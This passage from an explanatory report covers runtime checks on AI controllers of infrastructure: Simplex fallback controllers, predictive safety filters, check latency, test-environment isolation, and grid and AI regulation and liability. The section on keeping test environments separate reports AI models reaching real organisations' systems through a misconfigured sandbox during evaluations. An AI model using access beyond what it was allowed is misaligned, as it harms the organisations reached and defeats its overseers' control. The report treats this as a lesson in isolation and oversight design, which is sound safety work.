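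Rolling back a change is also an action, so it needs its own simulation check, run from the state the system has reached by then. If opening a power line has caused others to trip, closing it again may overload something else. Rollback can also fail because the change has cut off the connection needed to reverse it, as when Facebook's engineers lost remote access in 2021. Some routers guard against this by automatically restoring the old configuration unless an engineer confirms the new one within a few minutes.

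When an action can't be started small or rolled back, the checks before it have to be stricter. ADMIT, one of the methods Vyas and Mercangöz tested, assigns each command a reversibility category. Opening the valve that releases the reactor's gas, for instance, requires a recovery plan and evidence of high pressure. An operator could also require a wider margin or a pass from a second simulator for such actions. Easily reversed actions, such as those in DeepMind's building trials, need fewer precautions.

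### A trusted controller in reserve

A person watching a meter may react too slowly. The Simplex architecture, which dates from the 1990s, gives the job to software. The AI, or any other controller that nobody has fully verified, runs the equipment while a monitor watches. If the system reaches a boundary, a simpler trusted controller takes over. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) compares this to a driving instructor's car with two steering wheels and two sets of brakes. In the usual form, as *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) explains, engineers certify the monitor and the trusted controller in advance but don't have to certify the AI.

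The command that reaches the equipment is

u = u_trusted, if the system has reached the boundary

u = u_AI, otherwise.

The hard part is choosing the boundary, which has to lie some distance before the real limit. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour, which has not hit anything yet but can no longer stop in time.

In the invented town, the tank must stay above 1 m. Suppose the AI decides when the pump runs, and the trusted controller can only switch it on and leave it on until the tank is nearly full. With the pump off by day, the level falls by 0.5 m an hour. If the monitor reads the level every 6 minutes, the pump takes up to 30 minutes to start and the sensor may be wrong by 0.1 m, the boundary has to be at

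1 + 0.5 × (0.1 + 0.5) + 0.1 = 1.4 m.

Once running, the pump supplies 300 cubic metres an hour and customers use 250, so the level rises again. But if a hot day raises demand to 320, the level keeps falling even with the pump on, and the trusted controller only delays the shortage. Like a simulation, the boundary depends on a model of the tank and its demand, but this model is small enough for an engineer to check by hand.

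The best-known system in service protects fighter pilots. In May 2016 a student pilot lost consciousness in an F-16 over Arizona, and the aircraft dropped from 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in under ten seconds. Its ground-collision system rolled the wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The designers ranked doing no harm and not interfering above preventing collisions, because pilots can switch the system off. One pilot said a single false activation would probably make others switch it off. Hobbs and colleagues therefore don't count an activation as a nuisance if it comes with less than 1.5 seconds to spare.

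The F-16 case is evidence that switching can work, though the main controller there was a person, and the switch depended on a recovery that is nearly always right for an aircraft heading for the ground. Shutting down is a roughly equivalent recovery that is usually available to a chemical plant, but shutting down a power grid causes the blackout that the operator wants to avoid. A trusted controller is easier to build for one overloaded line or one tank than for a whole grid.

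Trusted controllers can also interfere with one another. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture* warns that protecting each component separately does not protect the system. For example, if two pumping stations draw from the same main, their trusted controllers may start the pumps at the same time and lower the pressure in the main too far.

Engineers must also decide when the AI gets control back. In the traditional design it never does, according to *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019). Returning control as soon as the system moves away from the boundary can make the two controllers alternate rapidly and wear out a pump. Many designs therefore wait for a set condition, such as a tank level of 2 m or a person's approval.

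### Requiring a way out

A predictive safety filter recalculates the boundary for every command instead of fixing it in advance. It permits an action only if it can find a safe continuation afterwards. In the version by Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, the filter looks for a sequence of N commands, u₀ to u₍N−1₎, such that

x₀ = the present state

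xᵢ₊₁ = f(xᵢ, uᵢ) for every step i from 0 to N − 1

xᵢ is in X and uᵢ is in U for every step i from 0 to N − 1

x_N is in S.

Here f is the model of the system, X the set of permitted states and U the set of commands that the equipment can carry out. S is a set of safe states from which a known controller can keep the system within its limits from then on. The AI's action passes if a valid sequence can begin with it. Otherwise the filter chooses the valid sequence whose first command is closest to the AI's and carries out that command instead. If the filter finds no valid sequence, it continues with the last one it found, which leads to S.

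Suppose the tank stands at 2.1 m and the AI proposes keeping the pump off for an hour. The level would fall to 1.6 m. If the pump then took 30 minutes to start, the level would drop to 1.35 m before rising, so a safe continuation exists and the filter allows the action. An hour later, the AI proposes another hour with the pump off. The level would end at 1.1 m, still within the limit, so a check of that hour alone would pass. But the level would then fall to 0.85 m, below the limit, while the pump started, so the filter rejects the proposal and starts the pump now.

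The requirement to end in S matters most when harm develops slowly. One fault in Vyas and Mercangöz's plant, a blocked hydrogen vent, takes nearly three hours to cause a shutdown. Their digital twin simulates only 30 minutes, so a plan that merely postpones the problem can look good in it. Setting S correctly is difficult because someone has to know which states are safe indefinitely.

So far the condition assumes that f is exact. Wabersich and Zeilinger allow for a model error at each step,

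e = f_real(x, u) − f(x, u),

and tighten the limits to leave room for it. If the original limit on some quantity is 1, the limit i steps ahead becomes 1 − εᵢ, where

εᵢ = ε × (1 − √ρⁱ) / (1 − √ρ).

The engineer chooses ε, the tightening for the first step. ρ lies between 0 and 1 and is larger if the system is slow to return to its planned course after a disturbance. Wabersich and Zeilinger used ε = 0.02 and ρ = 0.99 for a simulated pendulum, which makes the limits 2% tighter one step ahead and 36% tighter 19 steps ahead. A filter that looks further ahead therefore has less room to find a plan.

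They prove that every tightening covers model errors up to some size. If the real errors stay below that size with a probability of, say, 99%, and the filter can find a plan at the start, the system stays within its limits with at least that probability. Engineers have to estimate the error bound from data, and the guarantee lapses if the system enters a condition where the errors are larger. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021), in *Predictive control barrier functions*, acknowledge that minor deviations from the model can make the filter fail. They add a recovery calculation that steers the system back to where the original filter works. This calculation always has a solution because it allows the system to exceed its limits temporarily.

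*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) describes a similar approach. The architecture checks the reserve controller's plan while the system runs, so engineers don't need to verify that controller beforehand, and it too can be a neural network.

*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (Malik, 2026) combines a learned controller with a shield that simulates each action and removes unsafe ones. Malik found that methods designed only for safety were too cautious, and that learned controllers without the shield failed under stress. These tests ran in the Grid2Op simulator, so they don't show how well a shield works when its model of a real grid has errors.

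### When the check takes too long

Even a correct simulation result is useless if it arrives after the line has tripped. Rafy's program typically takes 0.18 milliseconds because it only has to calculate a linear power flow on 14 buses. Alibaba's network check takes about ten minutes. In Vyas and Mercangöz's experiment, the time adds up quickly because a language model proposes the action and may revise it up to three times.

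| Check on the AI's commands | GPT-5 nano: seconds per decision | GPT-5 nano: shutdowns in 20 scenarios | Mistral 7B: seconds per decision | Mistral 7B: shutdowns in 20 scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 7 | 76 | 7 |
| Review by the same language model | 20 | 6 | 66 | 7 |
| ADMIT's fixed rules | 28 | 5 | 196 | 7 |
| Fixed rules and simulation | 99 | 7 | 361 | 7 |
| Digital twin | 118 | 7 | 405 | 7 |

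*Without an AI, the plant shut down in 18 scenarios.*

The fastest fault, a failed pump, shut the plant down after 414 seconds (6.9 minutes). Mistral 7B with the digital twin needed 405 seconds on average, which would leave nine seconds, minus the time taken to detect the fault. The experiment paused the simulated plant while the software worked, so this problem did not appear. A faster computer would help, but it would not change how long the plant can run after the pump fails.

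The table also shows no benefit from the digital twin, even though it was an exact copy of the plant. Starting the spare pump solved many of the scenarios without any check. In four others, which involved a loss of cooling, no single action Vyas and Mercangöz tried kept the plant within its limits. The twin did help in an earlier series, in which GPT-5 nano could act every five minutes. Shutdowns fell from nine to five, partly because the twin stopped mistakes such as lowering the target level of a leaking tank.

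Operators can do much of the checking in advance. They simulate likely failures, approve a response to each and let an automatic system carry it out. Grid operators call these systems remedial action schemes. Like other approvals, the approvals for these responses expire when lines or power stations change.

If no prepared response fits and the check has not finished in time, the command should count as rejected. *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* advises that an agent whose verification fails should abstain and report the cause rather than invent the missing result. But rejection is safe only if doing nothing is safe, and in the chemical plant doing nothing usually ended in a shutdown. The shutdowns were expensive but tolerable, because 11 protective functions that the AI could not bypass stopped the plant before anything worse happened.

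A grid dispatcher who has no time to run a simulation may have to act on judgement, as E.ON's did at 22:10 on the night of the European disturbance. It is still worth running immediately afterwards, since it can show whether the grid would survive the next failure.

### Keeping the test environment separate

A simulation check relies on the simulated action staying in the simulator. On 30 July 2026 the AI company Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations during tests (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). Anthropic and its testing partner believed that the test environments had no internet access, and the models' instructions included this claim, but a misconfiguration had left a connection open.

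The earliest incident happened in April. Anthropic found all three in July, when it reviewed 141,006 test runs after a similar disclosure by OpenAI. The two organisations it had managed to contact had not noticed anything. This is Anthropic's own account. The company said it was discussing an independent review with METR, which evaluates AI systems.

Anthropic concludes that testers should verify every route to the internet before they start, monitor tests as they run, and secure test environments as they would any other system. The models also ran without some of the released versions' safeguards, because the tests were meant to measure their full abilities. That is common in testing, and it makes isolation more important.

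A digital twin is harder to isolate than a cybersecurity exercise because it needs a steady supply of live data. Engineers can bring the data in through a one-way link whose hardware cannot send commands back. The simulator should hold no passwords for live controllers, and a separate program should pass on approved commands. In Rafy's design, too, the AI has no credentials for the controls. Before each use, engineers can try to reach the live network from inside the test environment and confirm that the attempt fails.

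Telling an AI that it is working in a simulation does not replace these barriers. An agent searching for a good switching plan may try a hundred bad ones first, and if its commands reach real breakers, it will try the bad plans on the live grid.

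## What official guidance and law require

Authorities could ask an operator whose AI proposes switching orders to test the AI before using it, simulate each action before carrying it out, and show that the simulator matches the real grid. Recent texts on AI mostly cover the first of these. The other two appear mainly in power grid rules that regulators wrote without AI in mind.

*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) is voluntary guidance from the American cybersecurity agency CISA and eight partner agencies, including Australia's and Britain's. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is preparing a voluntary "profile" on AI in critical infrastructure. The EU's AI Act is binding law, but its duties for infrastructure have not started yet. NERC's reliability standards already bind the companies that run the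 North American grid.

| Text | Testing the AI system | Checking each action | Accuracy of the simulator | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint guidance, December 2025 | Yes, in stages | No, but it wants people involved | No | No |
| NIST's profile | Planned | Not announced | Not announced | No |
| EU AI Act | Yes, for high-risk systems | No | No | From 2 December 2027 |
| NERC's operating standards | No | Partly | Partly | Yes |
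| NERC's modelling standards | No | No | Yes, for planning models | Yes |

None of these texts requires the full-scale digital twin that Gartner recommends.

### Testing the AI system

The joint guidance that CISA and its partners issued on 3 December 2025 covers machine learning, language models and AI agents. It advises operators to start on test equipment, with rough simulations that let them repeat tests quickly, and then to run more realistic tests with hardware in the loop, still away from production. The AI should run on the live system only after those tests, for additional testing. The guidance adds that virtual controllers can speed up the work when physical effects don't need modelling. Operators have to judge carefully whether those effects matter, since a virtual controller would not have reproduced the missed flow-meter pulses in the tank program.

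The guidance also advises operators to learn how often the AI raises false alarms and misses real problems, and to compare the false alarms with how common real problems are. This resembles the calculation in the first section, where the trust a pass deserves depended on how many proposals were harmful. But all of this guidance concerns the AI as a whole, so an AI could complete every stage without anyone simulating a particular switching order it later proposes. The guidance also sets no accuracy standard for the test simulator, so an AI could do well in a grid model with the errors of 1996.

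NIST's profile is at an earlier stage. *Concept Note* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026) sets no requirements but lists what the profile should cover, including rigorous testing, predictable behaviour and safe failure. Its examples include an AI-powered digital twin that keeps data centres running in an emergency without overloading the local grid, and a plant-monitoring system that someone watches for conditions outside its verified range. The Bluebird team wants its air traffic twin to give the same kind of warning.

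No draft of the profile seems to have followed. NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017), a web page last updated on 30 September 2026, still lists only the concept note. The general framework that the profile will build on is also under revision, according to NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework*. A separate draft, NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2026), came out on 21 September and is open for comment until 30 November. The changes NIST highlights in it concern security, and none mentions AI. In November 2024, NERC published a white paper on AI in real-time grid operations, but its white papers don't create duties either.

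The EU's AI Act requires testing of AI systems that it classes as high-risk. Under Annex III, these include AI used as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. Railways and aviation have their own safety laws, which are meant to take up the Act's requirements later. As adopted in 2024, the Act defines a safety component as one that performs a safety function, or whose failure endangers people or property. An explanatory recital describes safety components of critical infrastructure more narrowly, as systems that directly protect the infrastructure but aren't needed for it to function, such as systems that monitor water pressure.

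It is hard to tell whether a switching optimiser qualifies, because its purpose is usually to save money but a bad plan could black out a city. A learned simulator that approves or blocks plans fits the recital better, because it exists to protect the grid and the grid can run without it. An ordinary power flow solver doing the same job probably falls outside the Act, because the Act doesn't count software as AI if it only follows rules that people wrote. An operator could therefore take on fewer duties by using the ordinary solver, which is usually also more accurate for this job.

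Article 9 requires the provider, normally the company that developed the system, to manage its risks throughout its life and to test it before sale or first use. The provider must set the measures and probability thresholds before testing, such as "no more than one harmful proposal in 1,000". Article 15 requires the system to have an appropriate level of accuracy, which the provider must state in the instructions, and to be resilient to errors, for instance through backup systems. Neither article sets a numerical threshold. Both concern the AI's own performance, and the Act has no separate accuracy requirement for the simulator. However, a provider who measured the rate of harmful proposals in a poor simulator would have weak evidence of meeting Article 9.

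These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amending law that entered into force six days earlier postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the systems in Annex III.

### Checking each action

The closest the joint guidance comes to a check on each action is its discussion of human oversight. It advises operators to limit AI's active control of equipment without a person involved, because of safety concerns and delays. It also warns that problems can escalate before operators notice them, and says that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT.

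When an AI only makes recommendations, CISA and its partners suggest putting them through the operator's existing procedure for approving changes. The recommendations are therefore simulated only if that procedure includes simulation. When an AI directly changes control logic, the guidance recommends safety thresholds, readings from alternative sensors, or points at which a person has to step in.

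NERC's operating standards go further, although they don't mention AI. TOP-002 requires transmission operators to analyse whether the next day's planned operations would exceed the grid's limits, both with everything in service and after failures. A switching plan prepared a day ahead, like the single-line plan in the first section, would be part of that analysis. TOP-001 requires operators to make sure someone assesses the grid's current condition, including possible failures, at least every 30 minutes.

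The 30-minute rule requires operators to check the state of the grid, not the action that led to it. If an operator assesses the grid at 14:00 and opens a line at 14:05, the next assessment may not come until 14:30. The rule could still have helped in the European disturbance of 2006, because operators would have had to assess the grid at least once in the 32 minutes between the opening of the Ems line and the trip that split the grid.

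A third standard, TOP-010, reflects what went wrong in Ohio in 2003. It requires operators to have a procedure for judging the quality of their real-time data and analysis, and a monitor that alerts staff when the alarm software fails. FirstEnergy's operators had no such warning. However, the standard lets each operator choose the criteria for good analysis, so it sets no limit on how far a predicted flow may differ from a measured one.

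These standards apply only to the power grid, so they do not cover an AI that proposes a pump schedule or a router configuration. Neither the joint guidance nor the AI Act requires anyone to simulate each proposal such an AI makes.

### Proving that the simulator is accurate

The grid also has the most developed rules on simulator accuracy. Several followed the sudden losses of solar generation in California and Texas. The American regulator FERC (the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission) approves NERC's standards and can order NERC to write new ones.

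| Rule | Who has to act | What they have to do | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| MOD-026 and MOD-027 | Owners of large generators | Compare models of the voltage and power controls with recorded behaviour | At least every ten years |
| MOD-033 | Planning coordinators, which plan the grid of a whole area | Compare their area's models with what the grid did | At least every two years |
| FERC Order 901 | NERC | Submit new or revised standards for inverter-based plants | November 2024, 2025 and 2026 |
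| FERC's registration orders | NERC | Determine which inverter-based plants must comply | May 2026 |
| NERC's alert of May 2025 | Generator owners, transmission owners and planners | Report what they have done about inverter models and performance | August 2025 |

*The MOD standards are described as they stood before Order 901.*

MOD-033 requires the planning coordinator to make two comparisons. It must compare a calculated power flow with real-time data, such as a result from the state estimator, and compare the simulated response to a real disturbance with the recorded response. If no suitable disturbance occurs within two years, the coordinator uses the next one.

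The planning coordinator decides how large a difference between predictions and measurements is unacceptable. If a model predicts 100 MW on a line and the meters show 108 MW, the model passes under a tolerance of 10% and fails under one of 5%. The standard requires someone to check for errors, but a model that complies with it may still be too inaccurate for a plan with a small margin. The standard also applies to the models that planners use, which can differ from the one in the control room.

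The ten-year interval for generators suits heavy machines better than inverters, whose software can change several times in that period. Applying rules for generators also would not show how customers' equipment behaves, such as the devices that count voltage dips in Virginia's data centres.

FERC issued Order 901 in October 2023. The order's four subjects are listed in *CMEP Track Day 1* (2026), a set of slides from MRO, the regional body that enforces NERC's standards in the middle of the continent: data sharing, model validation, planning and operational studies, and plant performance. The standards on performance came first. NERC's deadline for those on data sharing and model validation was 4 November 2025, and its deadline for those on studies is November 2026. FERC wanted all the standards to be enforceable before 2030. Plant owners have to comply with a standard only after FERC has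 approved it and its transition period has ended.

Many solar and wind plants were too small to fall under the standards, so the registration orders extended NERC's oversight to owners with at least 20 MVA of inverter-based capacity connected at 60 kilovolts or more.

NERC issued the 2025 alert at Level 3, its highest level, because the new standards would take longer. Recipients had to respond, but an alert is not a reliability standard, so a company that truthfully reported having done little did not violate a standard on that basis alone.

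Two more guidance documents are in draft, and neither will be binding. Slides from August 2026 by Texas RE, the regional body for Texas, describe a draft NERC guideline on bringing inverter-based plants into service. The draft recommends that manufacturers, owners and planners examine each plant as built, validate its model after the plant starts operating and repeat the tests periodically. Examining the plant as built could catch an installer's change to a protection setting that the design documents don't show. NERC also took comments until 3 September on a draft white paper about validating equipment models.

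### Who answers for a false pass

Suppose one company's AI proposes disconnecting a power line, the plan passes in another company's simulator, and a utility dispatcher carries it out. A second line then trips, and a city loses power.

The joint guidance states that "humans are responsible for functional safety" but doesn't specify which ones. It advises operators to define everyone's role in advance to avoid confusion about responsibility or liability after an accident. Operators should also negotiate contracts that require suppliers to explain a product's AI features, and should be able to switch those features off. Suppliers that find signs the AI can give improper advice should tell operators.

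Under NERC's standards, the transmission operator answers to the regulator. It can't transfer that duty by buying software, although it may be able to recover money from the supplier under a contract. Within the utility, blame may fall on the dispatcher who approved the plan, even if the error was a wrong breaker position that they could not have detected from the approval screen.

Under the AI Act, the provider is responsible for testing and accuracy. The deployer, here the utility, must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system and monitor how it works. A utility that develops its own AI is both provider and deployer. The simulator's vendor has few duties under the Act unless the simulator is itself high-risk AI or part of such a system. If a high-risk system causes a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, its provider must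 report this within two days.

Breaking these rules can lead to fines, but separate law covers compensation for the people harmed. The EU's revised product liability directive applies to products sold from 9 December 2026 and treats software as a product. Someone injured by a defective product can claim from its manufacturer without proving negligence, and that could include both the AI's provider and the simulator's vendor. The directive covers injury and damage to private property, but not a factory's lost production. It also excludes free open-source software developed outside a business, so an operator that relies on a free simulator may have nobody to claim from.

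It seems reasonable to hold responsible whoever could have prevented the error. An operator can usually correct a wrong relay setting in its model of the grid, or acceptance criteria that omit the N-1 check. A vendor can fix a solver that gives wrong answers to correct data. Responsibility is hardest to assign when an AI's search finds a plan that looks good only because of a gap in the simulator. Each product may have worked as its maker described, even though the combination failed. The utility connected them, so it is likely to be held responsible first unless its contracts assign responsibility differently.

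Any of these parties would need records to show where the error arose. The guidance recommends logging the AI's inputs, outputs and decisions under an identity separate from those of staff and other machines. For a simulation check, the operator would also have to keep the copy of the grid, the simulator version and the limits used, along with the predicted flows. In the 2006 dispute between E.ON and RWE, a dated copy of the limits in E.ON's software would have shown which relay setting its checks used that night, but not who was at fault.
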